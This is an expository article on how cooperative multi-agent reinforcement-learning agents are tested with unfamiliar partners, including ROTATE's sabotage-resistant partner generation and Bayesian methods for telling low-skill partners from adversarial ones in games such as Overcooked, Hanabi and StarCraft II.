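# Testing cooperative agents when a partner may be adversarial

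## How are cooperative agents tested with partners they have never met?

A cooperative AI agent is a program that works towards a goal with other programs or with people. For example, warehouse robots from two companies may have to lift the same box, and self-driving cars from several makers have to share a junction. The designer of one agent rarely controls the others and often cannot train it with them beforehand. Researchers therefore put the agent in a team with partners it has never met and measure how well the team does. Most of these tests assume that the partners want the team to succeed. This assumption is fair for a card game among friends but weaker for a power grid or road network, where an attacker may have taken control of a partner.

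Much of the work comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed so far. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, such as a single game, and the *return* is the total reward the team collects in it. In a fully cooperative task, every member receives the same reward, so a single return describes the whole team's result. The *tested agent* is the one under evaluation, and its *partners* are the other agents or humans in the team. The tested agent's policy normally stays fixed during the test, so the agent may react to what a partner does but is not retrained between games.

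### Self-play and cross-play

Two games dominate the field. One is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and serve it. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points, and an episode in the paper's experiments lasts 400 steps. Some kitchens are so cramped that the cooks block each other. In another, neither cook can reach everything, so they have to pass ingredients over a counter.

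Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who see everyone's cards except their own. The team tries to play cards in order from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for a maximum score of 25, and three wrong plays end the game. A player can use one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. There are too few tokens to describe every card, so good players use each hint to convey more than its literal meaning. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a benchmark for this reason.

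The way to train an agent for either game that takes the fewest resources is *self-play*, in which the agent plays with copies of itself. Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, but Carroll and colleagues explain why that success does not carry over to cooperative games. In a competitive two-player game, an opponent's blunder can only help a program that plans for the strongest reply, whereas in a cooperative game a partner's blunder hurts both players. In their small example, an agent takes the branch that yields 8 if its partner plays well, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst outcome in the game.

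Even two flawless partners can fail together if they have learned different conventions. Testers measure this with *cross-play*, in which they train several agents separately and pair each with the others. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve Hanabi agents with one method, varying the network design and the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a training run. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with each other. In one pairing, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

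A toy game from the same paper isolates the cause. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together in self-play settle on one of the nine, because they can agree on any of them. Separately trained agents match about one time in nine, for an expected 0.11 points. They would do far better with the 0.9 lever, the only one that a stranger can pick out from the description of the game. Hu and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, Other-Play, which shuffles interchangeable features such as card colours during training so that no convention can depend on them. In Hanabi it raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when combined with an extra training task.

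### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, challenged researchers to build agents that can work with unfamiliar teammates without agreeing on a plan beforehand. They called this *ad hoc teamwork*, and the usual example is a pickup football match. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, characterise the problem by assuming that the agent has had no chance to coordinate with its teammates in advance, cannot control how they behave, and shares a common objective with them.

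*Zero-shot coordination* is a narrower problem than ad hoc teamwork. In Hu and colleagues' setup, several designers agree on a learning method, train their agents separately, and then bring them together once. The agents have no time to study each other, and each may assume that its partner was also trained to meet strangers. An ad hoc agent, by contrast, may have to work with anyone and typically tries to learn a teammate's habits as they play. Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. The distinction has become less clear in practice, since some newer Overcooked kitchens require the two cooks to form a convention during the game. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) extends the idea beyond small games to language models that have to work together by talking freely, with no shared protocol.

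### The usual score, and what it leaves out

Cross-play pairs an agent with others trained by the same method. A broader test uses a *held-out partner pool*, a set of partners that the designers keep out of training. Bard and colleagues proposed a protocol for Hanabi in which the tested agent first sees ten games that the partner played with copies of itself, then plays one game with that partner. Testers then wipe the agent's memory and repeat the process at least 1,000 times for each partner, reporting the mean and standard deviation. In games with more than two players, a single partner policy fills all the other seats, so that poor coordination between two different partners does not count against the tested agent.

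The headline number is nearly always an average. Write J(π, σ) for the expected return when the tested agent's policy π plays with partner σ. For a pool of N partners σ₁ to σ_N, the score is

M(π) = [ J(π, σ₁) + J(π, σ₂) + … + J(π, σ_N) ] / N

*Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) defines robustness as an agent's mean return across an evaluation set in which every partner is equally likely. Recent work still reports mean returns. For example, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports them in Overcooked with separately trained agents, with proxies that imitate recorded human play, and with 73 human participants.

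An average of this kind depends heavily on who is in the pool. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Dizdarević and colleagues (2025) tested published Overcooked agents by hand. In the simplest kitchen, a human could make an agent stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion just by leaving plates on several counters. Testing with a pool that lacked such a partner would have missed this fault.

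The mean has another weakness, which is that it does not separate a poor agent from a poor partner. Two further definitions help here. The *best response* to a partner is the policy that earns the highest expected return with that partner. *Regret* is the gap between what the best response would have earned and what the tested agent did earn:

regret(π, σ) = J(best response to σ, σ) − J(π, σ)

Suppose an Overcooked agent plays with two partners. With a skilled cook it earns 160 points where the best response would earn 200, so its regret is 40. With a slow cook it earns 50 where the best response would earn 60, so its regret is 10. Its mean return is 105 and its mean regret is 25. The agent fell further short of the best response with the skilled cook, even though it earned more points. Its return with the slow cook is low mostly because even the best response would earn little with that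 partner.

A tester has to find the best response through further training. Carroll and colleagues approximated the best response to their human proxy by training an agent directly with the proxy they later used in the test. This "gold standard" agent earned less than self-play agents did with themselves, because the proxy's errors limited what any partner could achieve. It still earned far more than the self-play agents did with the proxy.

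### ZSC-Eval

*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the best response both to choose the test partners and to score the agent.

Wang and colleagues first generate candidate partners. Each candidate receives the ordinary game reward plus bonuses or penalties for particular events, so one cook may favour onions and another plates. Limits on the size and number of these bonuses and penalties rule out bizarre behaviour. The researchers say they keep the game reward to stop candidates from sabotaging the task. They also train an approximate best response to each candidate.

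The next step is to pick a small, varied subset of partners. Partners who look different may call for the same behaviour from a teammate, and testing with both then adds little. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the best responses rather than the partners. For each best response, they count how often each event occurs during play, treat the counts as a vector, and compute the similarity between every pair of vectors. The determinant of the resulting matrix is large when the vectors point in different directions and close to zero when some are nearly identical. They sample subsets repeatedly to find one with a high determinant. To vary skill as well, the toolkit adds versions of the chosen partners from earlier in training, when they scored about half as much with the best response.

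The score, *best-response proximity*, is the tested agent's return divided by the best response's return with the same partner. For the two cooks above, it would be 0.80 and 0.83. One minus the score is regret as a share of the best response's return. Using a share keeps the partners with the highest possible returns from dominating the result.

Wang and colleagues checked ZSC-Eval by comparing its rankings of five training methods in two Overcooked kitchens with rankings from play with humans. The rank correlations were 0.90 and 1.00, where 1 means identical order. When a pool of ordinary self-play agents was used instead, the correlations with the human rankings were only 0.70 and 0.10. Five methods in two kitchens is a small sample, and a single swap of neighbouring methods accounts for the 0.90. But the self-play pool's poor result is hard to attribute to noise, because the pool ranked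 first a method that came fourth in play with humans.

Wang and colleagues combine the ratios by averaging only the middle half, dropping the top and bottom quarters for statistical stability. They also recommend reporting the interquartile range, which covers the same middle half. This choice matters a good deal when partners may be hostile, because neither figure would change much if a tenth of all encounters ended in disaster. Scores based on the tail or the worst case are designed to detect those encounters.

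### Is cross-play between seeds enough?

Pools of this kind take effort to build, so most papers on zero-shot coordination instead use cross-play between agents trained by the same program with different random seeds. In theory, the test should use agents that independent teams have written from the same description of a method. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cross-play between seeds gives misleading results.

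One study tested Other-Play in Yokai, a cooperative card game, and imitated the variety of independent teams by changing details of the code, including the type of network, how its weights were initialized, the learning-rate schedule and the clipping of updates. This gave 22 implementations with eight seeds each, or 176 policies. The study excluded eleven implementations whose self-play score fell below 5, to avoid mistaking incompetence for miscoordination. Among the remaining eleven, agents from the same implementation but different seeds averaged 4.89 together (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17), and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94).

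The difference is negligible, and Wolski and colleagues conclude that for Other-Play the usual test is a reasonable substitute for the more resource-intensive one. They note that they studied only one game, one zero-shot method and one underlying learning algorithm, because a single training run could take nine hours. In one implementation, three of the eight seeds were noticeably weak, so a smaller sample could have distorted the average.

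Their result concerns different versions of one method, so it does not show how well agents work with partners of other origins. Hu and colleagues had already found that a self-play Hanabi agent scored 20.99 with agents that differed only in seed but averaged 9.15 with people from a board game club. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap for one reinforcement-learning method, which scored a near-perfect 24.43 in Hanabi cross-play between seeds but 4.41 with a bot that follows the conventions of a community of human players.

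In the same paper, the ranking of two agents reverses when their partner changes. Chirra and colleagues had language models write policies as computer programs, test them by self-play and revise them. With the human conventions supplied in writing, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 20.80 between runs, below the reinforcement-learning method, but 20.25 with the bot, far above it. In the new Overcooked kitchens, such programs beat the earlier methods they were compared with on cross-play in all six layouts, by 218 points to 23 in one of them. Chirra and colleagues call high cross-play scores between seeds necessary but not sufficient for working with strangers, which seems the right reading of both studies.

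### The assumption of good will

All of these tests vary the partner's habits, and some vary its skill, but they all assume that it intends to cooperate. Mirsky and colleagues allow a teammate to have private aims, such as a striker's bonus for goals, provided that these do not conflict with the common task. On their account, a striker who dribbles when a pass looks better is still trying to win. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists collaborative teammates among the field's key assumptions, and *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) states that the uncontrolled teammates are not trying to minimise the team's objective.

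A teammate in ad hoc teamwork must also be able to contribute something, even if it plays badly. Wolski and colleagues removed implementations that were too weak, and *ROTATE* (2025), a method for generating training partners, includes a competence requirement that discourages sabotage. Such filters make sense because a researcher who wants to know whether two agents can settle on a convention learns little from a partner that would break any convention. A high score on these tests is therefore no evidence of how the agent would fare with an *adversarial partner*, one that chooses its actions to lower the group's result.

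Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022) raised this gap in a short workshop paper, *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*. They had infrastructure in mind, such as power plants whose control agents must coordinate with unfamiliar agents from allied plants, and pointed out that an adversary might secretly control one team member. They thought a formal treatment would have to specify how adversarial agents enter the group, how much they differ from one another, and how the reward accounts for their number and type.

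In its discussion of evaluation, the paper notes that an agent may need to behave differently with an adversary than with a low-skill partner. It calls for methods that are "more risk-aware" and for a definition of success when some partners are likely to subvert the group's goal. It makes this request in a single paragraph, without offering a metric or an experiment.

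## Why can an agent that copes with low-skill partners fail with an adversarial one?

A *low-skill partner* shares the team's goal but often fails at its part. Fujimoto and colleagues did not explain why an agent might need to behave differently with such a partner than with an adversary. One reason is that a low-skill partner makes errors wherever it lacks skill, regardless of how much they harm the team, while an adversary chooses the most damaging errors. Another is that an adversary can learn the tested agent's habits and exploit them.

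### The same failure rate with different losses

Suppose a partner handles a long series of tasks. In 90% of them a failure costs the team 1 point, and in the other 10% it costs 10. A clumsy partner fails 40% of the tasks at random, so its average loss per task is

0.9 × 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.76

A saboteur fails every costly task and a third of the cheap ones. It also fails 40% of all tasks, but its average loss is

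0.1 × 1 × 10 + 0.9 × ⅓ × 1 = 1.30

This is about 70% more, and it is the largest loss any partner can cause the team at that failure rate. A designer who has tested an agent only with clumsy partners may know that it copes with a 40% failure rate but not how it would cope with an adversarial partner that fails equally often.

Real beginners' errors are less evenly spread than those of the clumsy partner in the example. If the costly tasks are also the hardest, an honest partner might fail 80% of them and enough of the others to reach 40% overall, for a loss of 1.12. Errors can therefore cluster on costly tasks without malice. But a beginner's errors still depend on difficulty, so a costly task that is easy to do is safe with a beginner. It isn't safe with a saboteur, who chooses which tasks to fail by their cost.

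In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained teams alongside a second learner, the Switcher, which chooses at each step whether a team member malfunctions and which one. The Switcher receives a fixed penalty for each malfunction, so it learns to trigger them when they do the most harm. In a simulated road network, it concentrated them at intersections and at entry and exit points. Teams trained with randomly triggered malfunctions performed much worse than teams trained with the Switcher.

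Teams thus seem to learn less from practice with random faults than from practice with selected ones. The experiment does not show that the better-trained teams could withstand a saboteur, because the faults in the tests occurred with a fixed probability at each step. Mguni and colleagues were considering failures such as stuck actuators, and they treat strategic adversaries as a separate problem.

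### Exploiting the agent's habits

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, point out that when an agent's policy is fixed, an attacker can treat the agent as part of the environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning to look for the most harmful way to behave. A low-skill partner may trigger a weakness once by accident, but an attacker that has found one can exploit it in every episode.

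In examples from the video game StarCraft II, four allied units fought three enemy units, and a trained attacker controlled one of the four. In one match, the attacker moved downwards and drew two allies away from the battle, leaving the last one to face three enemies. Another team had learned to pull damaged units out of the enemy's range because this works well with an honest partner. When the attacker advanced, two damaged allies fell back as if a healthy unit were coming to relieve them. This left a weaker ally exposed, and the enemy eliminated it.

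An agent's ability to withstand one kind of disruption is weak evidence that it can withstand another. Li and colleagues tested partners that act at random separately from trained attackers. They also found that a method designed to withstand corrupted observations did so, but failed when a teammate took hostile actions that were absent from its training.

### Patience and suspicion

An agent with a low-skill partner should compensate for the partner's errors, show it how to do better and wait while it improves. If the partner is an adversary, the agent should instead check its work, rely on it less and limit the damage it can do. Either approach can fail badly with the other kind of partner.

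Suppose the agent in the example takes time to teach its partner, whose failure rate then falls from 40% to 10%. If a clumsy partner's remaining errors still fall at random, the loss drops from 0.76 to 0.19 per task. A saboteur can reach the same 10% failure rate by completing every low-stakes task and failing every high-stakes one. The loss is then 1.00 per task, higher than the clumsy partner's before any teaching. Teaching may also reveal which tasks the agent considers important, and a saboteur can keep a helpful agent busy repairing small failures while a large one goes unnoticed.

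Treating an honest partner with suspicion increases the loss. If the agent takes all tasks away from the clumsy partner and nobody else can do them, every task fails and the loss rises from 0.76 to 1.90. Even with the saboteur, the loss would rise from 1.30 to 1.90, so containment helps only if somebody else can take over the tasks that matter.

The agent can sometimes protect itself without knowing which partner it has. If it does the high-loss tenth of the tasks itself, the loss is 0.36 with the clumsy partner and 0.30 with the saboteur, or 0.90 if the saboteur responds by failing every task it still handles. To do this, the agent must know in advance which tasks are high-loss and have time for them. Otherwise it has to judge from the partner's record which approach to take, which is hard.

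### How ROTATE generates difficult partners

*ROTATE* describes one of the most developed methods for generating training partners that expose an agent's weaknesses. Much of the method's design is meant to ensure that these partners are not saboteurs, so training with them may not prepare an agent for an adversary.

Most methods for ad hoc teamwork build a fixed set of partners and then train the agent with them. ROTATE alternates between creating partners and training the agent, for 20 or 30 rounds in its main experiments. In each round, it holds the agent fixed and trains a new partner to maximise the agent's regret, along with an approximate best response to that partner. It then adds the partner to a collection and trains the agent with partners drawn at random from the whole collection, so that the agent stays able to work with earlier ones.

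The partner that causes the agent the highest regret can still be bad for everyone, as a small game from the paper shows. Regret seems a better target than low return, because high regret means that a different agent would have done better, whereas a partner that minimises the return may be impossible to work with. In the game, the agent chooses A or B, its partner chooses X or Y, and the team earns the amount in the table.

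| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 5 | 1 |
| Agent plays B | 5 | 0 |

If the partner chooses X, the team earns 5 whatever the agent does, so regret is zero. If the partner chooses Y, the best possible return is 1, and an agent that plays A with probability p earns p on average, so its regret is 1 − p. Unless the agent always plays A, a partner that maximises regret will choose Y, even though Y always gives the team less than X.

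To prevent this, ROTATE adds a *competence bound*. The partner's objective becomes the agent's regret plus λ times the return that the partner earns with its best response, where λ is a weight set by the designer. In the small game, X now scores 5λ and Y scores 1 − p + λ, so any λ above 0.25 makes X the better choice. In general, the return V of the resulting partner with its best response satisfies

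V ≥ R_min + [λ / (λ + 1)] × (R_max − R_min)

R_max is the highest return any partner can reach with its own best response, and R_min is the lowest return any partner could force on the agent. With λ = 4, the partner must be able to reach a return at least 80% of the way from R_min to R_max.

This bound measures competence only from the start of an episode, so a partner can satisfy it by playing well along the path it takes when paired with its best response and ruining the task everywhere else. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, had already found such behaviour in agents trained to score well with their own kind and badly with others. These agents learned "handshakes", in which they used a partner's reactions to recognise whether it was familiar and, if it was not, sabotaged the game, for instance by doing nothing for the rest of the episode.

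ROTATE therefore also measures regret and competence from the middle of play. It runs the partner with the agent for a while, then replaces the agent with the best response and records what the new pair earns from there. It also makes the opposite swap. If the partner has already made the task impossible, even the best response earns little and the partner's objective falls. The paper proves a minimum level of competence for this version too, but only on average over the states visited in training, so a partner could still fail completely in a rare state.

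### Sabotage as a property of an objective

*ROTATE* defines sabotage as a property of the objective that produced a partner's behaviour, whereas earlier work treated it as a kind of behaviour. An objective encourages sabotage if a partner can score higher on it by becoming incompetent in states the two agents reach together. A partner is incompetent in a state if no agent could do well with it from there, which is a stricter condition than the current agent doing badly.

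The paper's example is a robot cook in a kitchen with a corridor one person wide. The robot cooks well, but if a partner comes too close, it makes a safety stop and stays still for the rest of the episode. Its best response keeps its distance and never triggers the stop. If another partner triggers it, the kitchen is blocked and no one can finish a dish. A designer who prioritized safety might build this robot. Training for high regret from the start of the episode could produce the same robot, because the stop lowers the return of an agent that triggers it but not the return of the robot's best response. The two robots would behave identically, but only the regret objective rewards the stop because it harms the team.

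The definition allows ROTATE to keep partners that are hard to work with. A competent partner that gives the agent a low return probably follows a convention that the agent has not learned, and training with it is useful. The definition is less helpful to a tester who has only the finished robot, because the tester cannot see the objective in the robot's behaviour. A team stuck in the corridor loses the same amount whatever the objective is.

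*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) also traces sabotage to the objective, but it restricts partners differently. Each partner must be the best response to at least one policy that the agent might play. In the paper's example, the agent chooses A or B. Its partner can choose D, which works if the agent plays B, or E, which gives the team −1 whatever the agent does. The requirement allows D and excludes E. If the agent plays A and B equally often, its expected return is then at least 0.5.

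Neither restriction implies the other. A partner can be the best response to some player from the start of the episode and still ruin the outcome in states it never reaches with that player. A competent partner also need not be the best response to any player.

### The sabotage game

A small experiment in *ROTATE* tests whether measuring competence in the middle of play makes a difference. Two agents play for up to five steps, each choosing H, T or S at every step. H and T allow cooperation. If either agent chooses S, the team receives −1 and the game ends. There are 341 possible histories after which the game is still going, and *ROTATE* measures how likely the last generated partner is to choose S after each of them.

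Training partners to maximise regret only from the start of the game gave a probability of S close to 1 in more than a third of these states. With the full ROTATE objective, the probability was close to zero in all of them. A competence bound applied only from the start helped less. Even with a weight of 5, the average probability of S was 0.21, whereas suitable weights in the full objective brought it to zero.

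The advantage was smaller in the six larger benchmark tasks. Adding the simpler bound to regret from the start narrowed the gap to ROTATE in four of the six, and the researchers conclude that this bound is enough to reduce sabotage there. They expect the full objective to matter more in a broader range of tasks, but so far the clearest evidence for it comes from a game designed to make sabotage easy.

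### Results in foraging and Overcooked

The six benchmark tasks are five Overcooked kitchens and Level-Based Foraging. In this version of foraging, two agents on a 7 × 7 grid must work together to collect each of three food items. The researchers compared ROTATE with six other methods, using 9 to 13 held-out partners per task. One of these methods, Minimax Return, uses the same alternating procedure as ROTATE but trains partners to minimise the agent's return. The table gives mean returns with the held-out partners.

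| Task | ROTATE | Best of the five remaining methods | Minimax Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging (% of food collected) | 89.5 | 85.8 | 19.0 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 107.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 186.2 | 258.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 75.3 | 64.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 77.9 |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 36.3 |

ROTATE came first in five of the six tasks, though its lead was small in some of them. In every kitchen, its score with models that imitate recorded human play was at least 61% of what those models scored when paired with themselves. Each of the other methods fell below 61% in at least one kitchen.

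In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has everything needed to make soup alone. A hostile partner could not reduce the return to zero, so the agent trained with Minimax Return still learned to cook. This helped with many of the held-out partners, especially those that performed only one role, but the agent did less well with the more cooperative ones. In foraging, where nobody can collect anything alone, the same training left the agent with almost nothing to learn from.

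The researchers also inspected the partners that ROTATE had generated. In Counter Circuit, they saw no blocking or hoarding, and no partner prevented deliveries. In foraging, two of the 30 partners had ended up standing still. The researchers also looked for handshakes, secret signals that a partner requires before it will cooperate, by mixing more and more random actions into each best response. A handshake should have caused a sudden drop in return at some level of noise, but the returns declined smoothly.

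### What the exclusion means for a test

ROTATE's training thus excludes saboteurs by design, and so does its test. Some of the held-out partners came from a method that rewards pairs for scoring well together and badly with others. The researchers tuned this method to avoid "too adversarial" partners, meaning those that earned a high return with their own best response and almost nothing with anyone else.

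Even the worst-case scores in the paper do not cover saboteurs, because the held-out partners are all cooperative. Each score is the agent's lowest result with any of the 9 to 13 held-out partners, as a share of the best known return with that partner. ROTATE's scores range from 0.34 to 0.79 and are the highest of any method in five of the six tasks. The tests do not measure R_min, the competence proof's term for the return that a hostile partner could force on the agent. The 0.5 in Lauffer and colleagues' example also does not cover hostile partners, since a partner that is free to choose E can force −1.

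*ROTATE* gives two reasons for leaving saboteurs out of training. First, ad hoc teamwork assumes partners who act in good faith, so an agent is unlikely to meet a saboteur in use. Second, an agent learns little from training with saboteurs. If the return is low whatever the agent does, it cannot find out which of its actions would have helped a competent partner.

The argument about teaching is persuasive, and the 19% that Minimax Return scored in foraging supports it, but it applies only to training. An agent with a fixed policy doesn't learn during a test, so how well saboteurs teach is no reason to exclude them. The remaining reason is the assumption that partners act in good faith, and whether that is reasonable depends on where the agent will work. It is reasonable for a kitchen shared with colleagues, but not for the power plants that Fujimoto et al. had in mind.

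A test with a saboteur is useful only if the agent's choices still affect the score. In the sabotage game, every agent scores −1 if its partner plays S immediately, so the result can't show which agent is better. Asymmetric Advantages would be more informative, because an agent that keeps cooking alone would score more than one that waits for a plate.

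## Can an agent tell a low-skill partner from an adversarial one?

An agent cannot observe its partner's intentions, so it has to infer them from what the partner does. If it knows how common each kind of partner is and how each kind behaves, Bayes' rule gives the correct inference:

P(adversarial | record) = P(adversarial) × P(record | adversarial) / P(record)

The record is the partner's successes and failures so far. P(record) is the sum of P(kind) × P(record | kind) over all kinds of partner.

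### What a run of failures reveals

Suppose that 5% of the partners an agent meets in use are adversarial (the *adversary share*) and that they always fail. Half of the rest are skilled and fail 5% of their tasks, and the other half are low-skill and fail 40%. After one failure, multiplying each type's share by its failure rate gives 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for an adversary, 0.475 × 0.05 ≈ 0.024 for a skilled partner and 0.475 × 0.4 = 0.19 for a low-skill one. The probability that the partner is adversarial is the adversary's portion of the total, or about 19%. The table continues the calculation and adds an adversary that copies the low-skill partner's failure rate.

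| Failures in a row | Probability of an adversary, if adversaries always fail | Probability of an adversary, if adversaries fail 40% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 19% | 8.6% |
| 2 | 39% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 62% | 9.5% |

In the middle column, each failure multiplies the odds that the partner is adversarial rather than low-skill by 2.5. In the last column, those odds never change because failures only rule out a skilled partner. The probability of an adversary therefore stays below 0.05 / 0.525, or about 9.5%, however many failures the agent sees.

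The agent can do better if it records which tasks the partner fails. A saboteur that matches a clumsy partner's overall failure rate by failing every high-stakes task still fails those tasks more often than the clumsy partner would. Three of those failures in a row again raise the probability that the partner is adversarial to about 62%. But if a tenth of tasks are high-stakes and each failure loses 10 points, the agent needs about 30 tasks to see three such failures, and loses 30 points in the process. If the high-stakes tasks are also so hard that an honest beginner fails 80% of them, the agent needs to see about ten such failures before the partner is more likely to be an adversary than a beginner.

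Bayes' rule needs a model of how adversaries behave. *Task-based ad-hoc teamwork with adversary* (Shafipour and Fallah, 2021) describes a method meant to work without one. In its foraging task, a learning agent works with five honest teammates that follow fixed rules and one adversary that surrounds items to keep the others away. The learner holds many candidate models of each teammate, all of which assume the teammate is honest, and uses them to predict which item the teammate will collect next. It discards models that keep failing. If no model of a teammate has any successful predictions, the learner treats that teammate as the adversary.

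Shafipour and Fallah's method identified the adversary better than the particle-filter method they compared it with. They write that the error converged to zero, but their plots show errors between roughly 0.3 and 0.7. The method also can't distinguish an adversary from an honest teammate that chooses items by an unfamiliar rule.

### Adversaries that build trust first

An adversary can cooperate until the agent relies on it. Suppose it performs like a skilled partner, failing 5% of its tasks, until a task comes up that is worth ruining. After ten successes, the agent can almost rule out a low-skill partner, but the probability of an adversary is 9.4%, close to the earlier ceiling. The agent can't use the partner's record to tell an adversary from a skilled partner until the adversary ruins a task.

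The agent's estimate of whether a partner is an adversary depends heavily on how it assumes adversaries behave. If it assumes that they always fail, one success reduces the probability to zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it again. If it instead knows that adversaries complete exactly ten tasks and then fail every time, a partner with ten successes has a 15% chance of being an adversary, and a failure on the eleventh task raises this to 76%. In practice, an agent will rarely know when an adversary will start to fail, and the first failure may do the damage.

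An adversary of this kind could probably also evade Shafipour and Fallah's method by occasionally collecting an item, because some of the honest models would then make a correct prediction.

### The Bayesian game

Game theorists model this situation as a *Bayesian game*. Each player has a *type* that affects the payoffs and that other players may not know, and all players start with the same prior probabilities over types. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) traces the idea to John Harsanyi, who in 1967 recast ignorance about the game as ignorance about a hidden variable. Reinforcement learning treats an unknown environment in much the same way, but the paper notes that an agent, unlike an environment, may want to hide its type.

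Li and colleagues, whose StarCraft II attackers appeared in the previous section, applied the Bayesian game to cooperative teams in 2023. At the start of each episode, a random draw determines whether an attacker will control one team member's actions for the whole episode and, if so, which member's. The other members don't know whether there is an attacker or which member it controls.

A team can plan for this in two ways. Here θ is the hidden assignment of types, H is what an agent has observed so far, and W(π, θ) is the lowest return that an attacker of type θ can force on policy π.

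*Ex ante*: choose π to maximise the sum over θ of p(θ) × W(π, θ)

*Ex interim*: choose π to maximise the sum over θ of p(θ | H) × W(π, θ)

An ex ante agent always weighs the possible attackers by their prior probabilities, so it partly trusts and partly guards against each teammate. An ex interim agent updates these weights as it observes its teammates, so it can cooperate more closely with those that seem honest and rely less on one that seems hostile.

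Li and colleagues prove that the ex interim policy does at least as well as the ex ante policy against the worst attacker as time goes to infinity. Their proof assumes that there are finitely many types and that each has a prior probability above zero. Under these conditions, the agent's belief converges to the true type, and the ex interim policy is then optimal for that type.

The result depends on that convergence, which requires the types to leave different evidence. This requirement is fairly mild in Li and colleagues' model because every honest member plays the trained policy, so an attacker can do harm only by departing from it, which usually leaves some evidence. If the team may also include honest partners who play badly, an attacker can imitate them and still do harm, as in the last column of the table. The theorem also gives no guarantee for a battle that ends after a few minutes,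 where the agent may not identify the attacker until it has lost.

*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) summarises 2016 results on ad hoc teamwork by Albrecht and colleagues. Under certain conditions, an agent that updates its beliefs in the standard way eventually predicts its partners' behaviour correctly, but it may never learn the true distribution of their types.

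### Experiments with learned beliefs

To update its beliefs exactly, an agent would need the other agents' policies, which it does not have once deployed. Li and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate the types from an agent's own history, using the true types as labels during training. Their method, EIR-MAPPO, gives this estimate to the policy and trains the policy alongside an attacker. The attacker updates more often, so it stays close to the most harmful response. They compared the method with several others, including a version without beliefs (the ex ante approach) and a version that received the true types.

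They used three tasks:

- In a matrix game, two agents score by choosing the same action in one state and different actions in another. An agent should coordinate with an ally but choose at random with an attacker, which secures about half the points over 100 rounds.
- In foraging, four agents collect food on a 12 × 12 grid. The researchers turned off collisions so that an attacker could not simply block the others.
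- In StarCraft II, the teams fight the four-against-three battles described earlier. The attacker cannot fire on its allies.

Li and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and then froze the policies. For each frozen team, they trained a separate attacker in every position. This gave ten attacks in the matrix game and 20 in each of the other tasks. The attackers could use the full state of the game while training but only their own observations during the test.

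EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest return achievable under attack in all three tasks and matched the version that received the true types. Without an attacker, it cooperated about as well as agents trained the ordinary way. Li and colleagues also averaged the results over trained attackers, random partners, corrupted observations and attackers trained against other methods. On average, EIR-MAPPO beat the baselines by 5.81% in the matrix game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft II.

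The match with the fully informed version is the most informative result, since it suggests that the learned beliefs were good enough for the decisions these tasks required. But the tests involved at most one attacker, which kept its role for the whole episode, and training included no honest low-skill type.

The share of training episodes that contained an attacker also matters, and here it was half. Suppose the belief network has learned this base rate and gives a 90% probability that a team contains an attacker. If only 5% of teams contain one in actual use, the same evidence supports a probability of 32%. A designer would have to correct for the difference or accept many *false alarms*, in which the agent treats an honest partner as adversarial.

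### What has followed

Later researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (2026) points out that earlier work on robust teams keeps each player's type fixed, whereas the hidden state of a market changes over time. The same objection applies when an attacker takes over a partner halfway through a task.

*BARD-MARL* (2026) concerns traffic signals that coordinate by exchanging learned messages. It summarises each agent's behaviour as a graph of states and actions, then uses an outlier-detection algorithm to rank the agents by how unusual they are. The aim is to find agents that are no longer trustworthy, whether they are faulty or malicious. This is enough for an operator who will disconnect the agent in either case, but an agent choosing between helping a partner and containing it needs to know whether the partner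 is faulty or malicious.

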